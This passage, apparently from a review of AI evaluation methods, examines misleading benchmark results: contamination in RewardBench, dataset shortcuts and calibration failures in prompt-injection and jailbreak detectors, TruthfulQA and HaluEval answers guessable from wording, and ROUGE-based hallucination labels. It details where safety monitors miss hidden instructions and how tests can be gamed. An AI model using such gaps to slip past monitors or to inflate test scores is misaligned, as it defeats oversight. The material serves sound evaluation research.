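Contamination can inflate scores by more than lucky selection does, but finding test prompts in the training data does not show that they raised the score. *RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models, warns that some models might have trained on data from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two of its sources. In October 2024, a reward model from Skywork AI led the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then told the company that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the test set.

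Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, checked their data and two other public collections with the maintainers' script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

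Most of the overlap in Skywork's data came from prompts that one of Meta's Llama models had generated. The maintainers suspected that Llama had trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them, so the overlap could have arisen without anyone at Skywork copying the prompts.

Liu and colleagues then retrained their two reward models on the cleaned data. The smaller model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas both should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing every remaining match made almost no difference. The overlap may not have helped because seeing a prompt in training does not show a model which of the two replies is marked as better in the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Gains of about half a point are too small to prove that cleaning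 helped, but the retraining is good evidence that contamination did not put these models at the top.

Repeated selection is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to compare eight loss functions, the formulas that training minimises. The best five scored within half a point of each other. Further filtering of the training data raised the larger model's score to 96.8, but they withheld that version, partly because they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward model.

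Contamination remains a concern for this kind of benchmark. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes it for both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Developers now often filter their training data to reduce it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and removed 27. Its rules required either an exact match or shared phrases plus a shared detail such as a name or title. Filters like this catch near copies but can miss paraphrases.

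As a remedy, Hardt proposes fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before comparing them, which does not require knowing what each model has already seen. The comparison then shows which model does best with equal preparation. Someone who plans to use a guardrail without fine-tuning it still needs to know how the unmodified version performs.

### How much reuse can explain

Luck in choosing the best-scoring version can explain many small leads. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a guardrail with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a developer who tries a few dozen settings could gain several points by luck. But luck cannot explain the largest reversal in Young's study, a swing of about 50 points between two guardrails. Even the best of 1,000 independent versions would gain only about 6 points by luck on a 500-item test.

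Memorisation could produce a gap of any size, so it needs a direct check, such as a rebuilt test set like the ones Recht and colleagues made. If a method keeps its lead on the rebuilt test and loses it only on data from other sources, neither lucky selection nor memorised items explain the loss.

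## Malicious-prompt detectors that learn to recognise the dataset

Even when a detector's high score does not come from lucky selection or memorised prompts, the detector may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of what the label means. This violates Premise 2, that the score reflects the target property and not features specific to the dataset.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. The attacks come from a website that puts a row of asterisks above each post, and the row remains in 450 of the attacks but appears in none of the harmless prompts. A detector that looks only for the asterisks catches 450 attacks and clears all 500 harmless prompts, so it scores 95%. A random split puts asterisks in both the training and the test items, so the test cannot reveal the problem. On a balanced test without asterisks, the detector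 flags nothing and scores 50%. Developers make such shortcuts more likely when they take attacks from some sources and harmless text from others.

### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this practice inflates scores, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include blunt harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material such as an email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. After Fomin merged two password datasets, six of the resulting 17 were entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed. The detectors were linear probes on the activations of four language models.

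In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Nearly every test prompt therefore has close relatives in the training data. *Leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation (LODO) removes them:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a probe on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
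4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn.

Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds and computed a single AUROC for each model:

| Model | Cross-validation | LODO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.153 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.169 |

Both Qwen probes scored slightly higher than the Llama probe under cross-validation but much lower under LODO. When every score is close to 1, leads as small as 0.002 decide the ranking.

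The size of the drop varied greatly between datasets. Six of them come with an official test split, so Fomin could compare a Llama probe that had trained on the same source with one that had not:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
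| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Results on one model are also a poor guide to results on another. When InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the smaller Qwen probe caught none.

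Fomin works for Zenity, a security company that could benefit from doubts about existing detectors. But the drops in these tables are in Fomin's own probes, and the code is public.

### Is the drop real?

One weakness of the pooled AUROC is that it compares scores from differently trained probes. Suppose one probe gives an attack 0.9 and a harmless prompt 0.6, while another gives an attack 0.4 and a harmless prompt 0.1. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. After pooling, the second attack scores below the first harmless prompt, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The five cross-validation probes learn from nearly identical data, so their scores should be comparable. The LODO probes differ more, so pooling could cause some of the drop.

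Accuracy on a single dataset avoids this problem, since one probe scores every item. Mixed datasets are the most informative, because a probe cannot do well on them by giving every prompt the same label. Fomin reports an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets. Including the sixth, BIPIA, raises the reported average to 41.1 points. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code, 95% of them with planted instructions. The 41.1-point average cannot be correct for the main Llama probe, which classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly when that dataset was held out. The probe therefore lost at most 36.9 points on BIPIA, and it lost less on every other mixed dataset.

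Accuracy is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, although the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. On BIPIA, the best threshold would have raised F1 by 17 points, so much of the loss there came from a poorly chosen threshold. On Jayavibhav, it would have added less than one point, so the 25-point drop there seems to be a real loss of ability to separate attacks from harmless prompts. The accuracy gaps therefore resolve the worry about pooling for at least some datasets, but 8.4 points is not a precise measure of the problem.

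### Are shortcuts the cause?

Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so prompts clearly contain the information a malicious-prompt detector would need to use their source as a shortcut. But emails and password requests also differ in subject, so being able to tell them apart doesn't prove that a detector relies on their source.

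To look for shortcuts inside the detectors, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The detector gives feature j a weight w_j, and Fomin measured how well the weight survives when a dataset is missing:

retention of j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (w_j without dataset i) / w_j

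Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, 1.8 without the Enron emails and 0.1 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, which suggests that nearly all of its apparent value came from Jayavibhav. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 were on Gemma. On Llama, the count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

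A legitimate feature can also have low retention. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks and accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts. A feature that correctly recognised requests for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because it would help the detector classify few of the remaining prompts.

When Fomin removed all 14 features, AUROC fell by only 0.1 points. Fomin's explanation is that other features took over their work, and the paper does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin also tried seven remedies:

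| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Give large datasets less weight, by the square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Give large datasets less weight, in proportion to their size | −1.0 |
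| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |

Deleting 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset also seem to carry some information about malice. Removing those directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the attacks themselves rather than from shortcuts. A left-out dataset can contain attacks unlike any in the others, which would violate premise 4, that cases elsewhere are of the same kind. When Fomin left out both datasets of blunt harmful requests at once instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so the probes had evidently learned something useful about one set from the other.

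LODO also has limits. If the datasets share sources or methods, the training data still resembles the dataset left out. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. If none of the datasets resembles a developer's real traffic, the LODO score could be too high or too low. LODO also tests detectors only on fixed prompts, not against attackers who adapt to the detector. Finally, researchers cannot run LODO on a finished detector unless they can retrain it.

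### Changing the prompt instead of the detector

A more direct test for shortcuts keeps the detector fixed and alters one property of the prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that scored at least 98% on familiar data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of attack prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same innocent requests, the probes cleared most of them. These are the results for probes trained with harmless prompts from a dataset called Alpaca and tested on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests:

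| Model | Original attacks | Innocent content, same form | Innocent content, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column is strong evidence that the probes responded to the form of the request. The last column is weaker evidence, because these probes may label any unfamiliar wording as harmless. Probes trained on other attack datasets missed most of AdvBench, and one caught only 0.4%.

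A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with most accuracies above 95%, so the benchmark does not require any understanding of harm. The language models themselves had that understanding. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, they labelled at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets.

Researchers sometimes introduce the shortcut themselves. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a harmfulness score on prompts in simple codes such as base64. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the score appeared robust to disguised attacks, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. A measure of how evenly the characters were distributed reached at least 0.997 without a language model. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, the harmfulness score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

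### Finished detectors on other benchmarks

The probes in these experiments were built for research. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 publicly released prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and on tool outputs from two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate, so misplaced thresholds cannot explain the differences. These are the shares of injections that four of the detectors caught:

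| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard led Horizon-Labs by 57 points on BIPIA but trailed it by 80 on AgentDojo. Its lead on BIPIA is an illusory gain if its developers or users assume the result also applies to agents. Across all 15 detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.01 (1 means identical orders, and around 0 means unrelated ones). The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28.

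PIGuard's published training data explains much of its BIPIA score. The data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which contain 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails but none of the attack texts that Liu used for testing. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with the nine it had not trained on. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool output. Horizon-Labs had trained on planted instructions in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attack texts in those parts of its training data.

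False alarms were more predictable, as detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the maximum attack score, and at its default threshold its false alarms would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, similarly compared 19 guardrails across eight domains. They collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 safety rules, and used language models to write more than 100,000 examples that break or respect them. No guardrail had the best F1 in every domain. LLM Guard led on social media, IBM's two Granite Guardian models on human resources, finance, law, education and code, and MDJudge 2 on cybersecurity.

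Newer versions were not always better. Llama Guard 4 beat Llama Guard 2 on all three social media sets but trailed it on the benchmark's other nine sets. On items based on the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 6.0, while Llama Guard 2 had 64.4. Kang and colleagues describe the data as balanced, and a guardrail that flags everything in a balanced set has an F1 of 66.7. On items based on the EU AI Act, only one of the 19 guardrails beat that score, with 67.9.

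These scores do not show that the weaker guardrails fail at their intended job. Meta, for instance, did not design Llama Guard to enforce every company's hiring rules. Language models wrote the examples, which may differ in style from what real users write. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

### Confident mistakes

A detector's score often looks like a probability, and the surrounding software may treat it as one. A detector is *well calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are attacks. On new data, both calibration and a threshold chosen on old data can fail, even when the detector still ranks attacks above harmless prompts.

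Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds on a curated set of harmless instructions so that about 5% of them would trigger an alarm. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it monitored. Resetting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms, but on Llama-3, MTK then caught 0.2% of one family of attacks despite an AUROC of 0.918 for that family. This is possible because AUROC counts every harmless prompt equally. If all the attacks score above 92% of harmless prompts but below the top 5%, the AUROC is at least 0.92, yet a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks.

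*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) distinguishes detectors whose thresholds are badly set from detectors that rank inputs badly. Biswas set each detector's threshold on standalone prompts, allowing 1% false alarms, and kept it fixed for instructions hidden in documents. A general language model asked to judge the inputs missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions that tried to change the form of an answer, for example by translating it. Its AUROC was still 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. A specialised detector, ProtectAI-v2, missed 69.3%, but its AUROC was 0.424, which is worse than guessing. With a threshold chosen on the new data to allow 1% false alarms, it missed 99.3%.

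Biswas also warns that the usual average calibration error can hide missed attacks. In one test, the error for Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so they had little influence on the average. However, the 0.907 shows that the detector gave attacks low scores, which is a serious problem but not quite the same as poor calibration. A detector that gave every input a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated for this mix, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93.

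Biswas's main result is that detectors rated the attacks they missed as at least 99% likely to be harmless. This follows largely from the detection thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, any missed attack must have been rated at least 99.6% likely to be harmless. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that most missed attacks scored well below the threshold.

Changes to the underlying language model might also cause confident mistakes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports an experiment that simulated model updates by adding noise to the numerical representations a safety classifier reads. Calibration error rose from 6.1% to 26.9%, and at the highest noise level only 36% of the high-confidence predictions were correct. Artificial noise may not resemble a real update, so these figures don't predict how a classifier will perform after one, but they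 are a reason to retest it.

### Harmful prompts and successful attacks

A detector that recognises harmful prompts on new data may still be poor at catching the ones that work. Luo and colleagues put each of 100 harmful requests inside a jailbreak, and 27 of the resulting prompts got Llama-3.1-8B to produce harmful content. The researchers' harmfulness score separated the 100 prompts from harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803. But a randomly chosen successful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time.

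A filter based on this score, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, would have blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. It would still have prevented about 2.6 times as much harm as blocking prompts at random. But a developer who measured only how many harmful prompts the filter blocked would overestimate the harm it prevented. Premise 3 fails here because the labels record harmful intent, while the developer wants to know about successful attacks.

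The activations did contain information about which attacks would succeed. Using the same internal signals, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on attack outcomes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on unseen requests. The reversal did not hold when Mistral was the target. In that case the scores had little relation to success, with AUROCs between 0.386 and 0.491. Other language models judged which attacks had succeeded, and they often disagreed. The results show that a good harmfulness score need not predict success, but 27 successes on one model are too few to say how often the order reverses.

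## Truthfulness tests whose answers can be guessed from their wording

Premise 3 requires the labels to measure the property a benchmark is named after. The degree to which a test measures that property is its *construct validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 psychology paper and divides it into two parts. Scores on different tests of the same property should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that property from others (discriminant validity). *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test without construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading.

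A multiple-choice test can have this problem even if its answer key is perfect, because a model may find the right option without having the property the test is meant to measure. The best-studied example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. It was designed to test whether models trained on human text repeat the falsehoods in that text. The best model in the original study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

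In the original test, the model writes its own answers, and people or another model grade them. Many researchers use a multiple-choice version called MC1 instead. Each MC1 question has one correct option and several wrong ones, so random guessing scores about 22%.

### Guessing without the question

In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, who had been using MC1 in a Google DeepMind project, described two ways to find the correct option without reading the question.

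The first trick relies on each question having only one correct option, so any option that would make another true must be wrong. When the question is whether water can be turned into wine, "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" implies "Yes, water can be turned into wine", so the first cannot be the only correct answer. The second trick is to pick the odd one out. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Five of the options involve falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love, and the sixth is that nothing happens.

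Turner went through 256 questions by hand and found only 37 on which neither trick helped. Always choosing the odd one out would score 73%. Applying whichever trick leaves fewer options, then guessing among those, would in theory score 79.6%, although Turner later noted that a labelling mistake may have made this figure slightly too high. When Turner had a Gemini model apply this rule without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%, compared with GPT-4's 60% at its release.

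HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, is even easier to game. An earlier ChatGPT model wrote the false answers in its question-answering part. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that these average 11.2 words, while the correct answers average 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that labelling an answer false whenever it is longer than 27 characters gives 93.3% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. The best rule based on length scores 82.6% on HaluEval's dialogues and 67.4% on its summaries.

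### The benchmark's creators reply

These results show that a model could do well on both tests without being truthful, but not that any model had done so. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by TruthfulQA's creators, introduced a binary version that pairs each correct answer with a single wrong one, of similar format and length where possible. It compared the same models' scores on the old and new versions. The scores were very highly correlated, and nearly all the models scored higher on the binary version. If the extra options had been giving away the answer, capable models should have scored higher on the old version. The paper concluded that the old results were probably valid, but recommended the new version in case future models learn to exploit the old format.

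The higher binary scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random guess is also more likely to be right with two options. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest. It will score 80% on the binary version and about 69% on MC1. If the tricks let it answer half of the remaining MC1 questions correctly, it will score 80% on both. So even if a model scores higher on the binary version, up to 11 points of its MC1 score could still come from the tricks. The correlation is more reassuring, because if the tricks had helped some models much more than others, the new version should have changed their ranking.

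Whether a model can use these tricks also depends on how researchers run MC1. The original code computes the probability the model assigns to each answer given the question, then picks the most probable one. The model never sees the options side by side, so it can't look for the odd one out. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) still reports MC1 scores computed this way. The objection applies mainly when a model is shown all the options at once, which is now common. Some researchers have switched to the binary version because of this objection, as in *Truth Neurons* (2025).

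The binary version leaves another problem unsolved, because the highest scorers are now often the most capable models in general. This raises a question of discriminant validity, which is whether the test measures something distinct from general ability. TruthfulQA's creators accept that a good score takes both background knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth. They also point out that chat models score well above base models (those trained only to predict text) that do equally well on standard tests of ability. Something other than general ability therefore affects the score, but a newer model's lead over an older one may still come mostly from knowing more.

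### Six features of an answer

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether the new version had removed the clues in the wording. They described each answer by six features: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with a negation, how much it hedges, its length, the average length of its words and how varied its words are. A simple classifier trained only on these features, without seeing any questions, correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUROC was 0.715.

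Negation mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because the truthful answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". But it means that a model that tends to give negative answers will look more truthful than it is.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had already reached 83% on the binary version without the questions. They fine-tuned a small language model on half of the answer pairs and tested it on the other half. That score is harder to interpret because many answers are complete statements, which a language model may be able to classify as false using facts learned in training. For example, it could reject "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" as an established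 fact without the question. The six-feature classifier cannot draw on such facts, so its 68.9% is better evidence of clues in the wording. Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model does not necessarily use these shortcuts when it is given the question.

To remove the clues, Namjoo and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train the six-feature classifier on all the pairs.
2. Remove the pair that most strongly reinforces the patterns it uses.
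3. Retrain and repeat until the classifier's AUROC is at most 0.53.
4. Put back any removed pair that does not push the AUROC above that limit.

This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier was right 52.2% of the time. The researchers then ranked 14 language models on the full and cleaned sets, and the rank correlation was 0.915. Because the cleaned pairs are also in the full set, the two rankings were bound to agree to some extent. Random subsets of 476 pairs give a fairer comparison, and their average correlation with the full set was 0.961. About 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation with the full set than the cleaned set did.

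This supports the creators' view that clues in the wording did little to change the ranking of existing models. The evidence is limited, though, since most of the 14 models are small and some date back to GPT-2. A ranking is easier to preserve when the models differ greatly in ability than when they are closely matched.

Methods that learn from TruthfulQA are another matter. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on the representations that various models compute for the true and false answers. They tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs with the clues deliberately reversed, so that the false answer contained the negations and hedges and the true one was a short, positive statement. These are some of the results:

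| Model supplying the representations | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| None (six features only) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the first four classifiers had learned something that led them to wrong answers. Training on the cleaned pairs significantly improved the scores of five of the nine classifiers. It made no significant difference to any of the nine on another 131 pairs, which were written without regard to the clues. The reversed test is an extreme case that real data would rarely resemble, but it gives critics of the benchmark good reason to doubt gains from training on TruthfulQA.

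Cleaning can also miss clues it wasn't designed to find. Other researchers had cleaned HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to make it harder to answer without the context. A classifier that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on the answer options alone scored 87% on the original and 93% on the cleaned version.

### Methods that raised TruthfulQA scores

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced *inference-time intervention*, which adds a vector associated with truth to some of a model's activations as it writes. It greatly raised scores on TruthfulQA and encouraged work on other forms of *steering*, or changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Models were meant to take TruthfulQA without seeing examples from it, but steering studies often train on some of its questions and test on others.

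Turner and Kurzeja's own project did this too. They trained a steering vector for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 256 MC1 questions to make the correct answer more probable and an incorrect one less probable. Accuracy on other MC1 questions rose by 16 points. Putting the same 256 examples in the prompt added only 4 points, so steering seemed clearly better.

The team also tested the vector on part of HaluEval, but mistakenly reversed the correct answers. Measured accuracy rose from 25% to 56%, which looked like confirmation on independent data until the team found the error. If every item had two possible answers, accuracy actually fell from 75% to 44%. Even with correct labels, HaluEval would have been poor confirmation because of the length clue.

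Steering's advantage over prompting disappeared with the next version of Gemini 1.5. Steering raised the TruthfulQA score from 75% to 92.6%, but 256 examples in the prompt raised it to 95%. The newer model was apparently better at learning from examples, and steering no longer improved the answers the model wrote in its own words. Turner and Kurzeja call the result largely negative.

By the definition used here, the gain over the unsteered model was not necessarily illusory, since it reappeared on the new version of Gemini. The gain over prompting did not last. It is also unclear what the model learned from either method. It may learn from TruthfulQA examples to be more careful about misconceptions, but it may also learn which options tend to be correct on this test. In the prompting experiments, adding more TruthfulQA examples improved results on two tests of general knowledge and lowered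 them on HaluEval's question-answering part. The model therefore probably learned more than how to take one test, but HaluEval's length clue makes the drop hard to interpret.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", needs no training. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction of the next word after each one. DoLa favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last:

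score of a word = log(probability at the last layer / probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose the last layer gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.4, while the earlier layer gave them 0.1 and 0.4. The ratios are 3 and 1, so DoLa chooses "Canberra" although "Sydney" is more probable. DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters in the later layers.

DoLa's inventors tested it only on the first generation of Meta's Llama models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried it on ten models from seven families, using MC1 and FACTOR, a test in which the model must prefer a factual continuation of a news text to false ones:

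| Model | MC1, normal | MC1, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
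| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

The gain on Llama 1 appears on both tests, but it does not carry over to most other models. Pythia gained 3 points on MC1 and lost 3 on FACTOR. The table slightly overstates DoLa's performance, because the researchers reported each model's results with the settings that scored best on the test itself.

Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in the original scoring. DoLa's inventors had added up its raw scores over the words of an answer without first converting them to probabilities, which can unfairly raise or lower the scores of longer answers. On MC2, a version of the test with several correct options, they had reported that DoLa improved Llama 1's score from 0.41 to 0.64. With the conversion, the score with DoLa was 0.52.

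Da Silva and colleagues found a reason DoLa fails elsewhere. In several models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both jump at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one does little to separate them.

### Labels that count matching words

To test a hallucination detector, researchers need answers that somebody has marked as right or wrong. To avoid paying people, researchers often use ROUGE, a measure of the overlap between an answer and a reference answer. A common version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side:

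ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared sequence / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Researchers often mark answers with a ROUGE score below 0.3 as hallucinations. Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "William Shakespeare". The answer "The play Hamlet was written by the English playwright William Shakespeare around 1600" has 13 words, two of which match, so it scores 4/15, or 0.27, and is marked as a hallucination even though it is correct. The wrong answer "William Wordsworth" scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes.

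Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested detectors on the same answers with two sets of labels, one from ROUGE and one from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct. These are the AUROCs of four detectors on questions from Google searches:

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, model's labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
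| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. Eigenscore and eRank use patterns in the model's activations.

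The largest drop in the table, from 0.852 to 0.584, is 31% of the original score. The paper's abstract reports it as 45.9% because the researchers divided the difference by the lower score. For claims of progress, the change in the methods' ranking matters more. eRank scored higher than semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels, but lower with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Since the questions and answers were the same, only the labels can explain the reversal, which makes this an unusually clear example of premise 3 failing. Other results changed less, and on trivia questions, perplexity and semantic entropy did better on Llama's answers with GPT-4o-mini's labels than with ROUGE's.

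GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes, so the researchers had three people judge 200 of Mistral's answers. On a measure of agreement with the human verdicts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.723 and ROUGE 0.142. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE disagreed, so ROUGE would probably score higher on a random sample. The result is still good evidence that GPT-4o-mini is usually right when the two differ.

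Much of the problem comes from answer length. Nearly every answer longer than about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not it was true, and Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.89 on Mistral. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, adding no information, AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

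But length can sometimes be a valid clue. Even with GPT-4o-mini's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. When the researchers gave Mistral five example answers to show the format, the average length of several answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across three datasets. Semantic entropy did slightly better, at 0.732, but Eigenscore and eRank did slightly worse, at 0.694 and 0.697. On Llama, semantic entropy scored 0.773 and average length scored 0.721. Developers can use a trivial baseline like this to measure how much a complicated detector adds. On Mistral, semantic entropy added about 0.02 and the other two added nothing.

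### Made-up answers and natural mistakes

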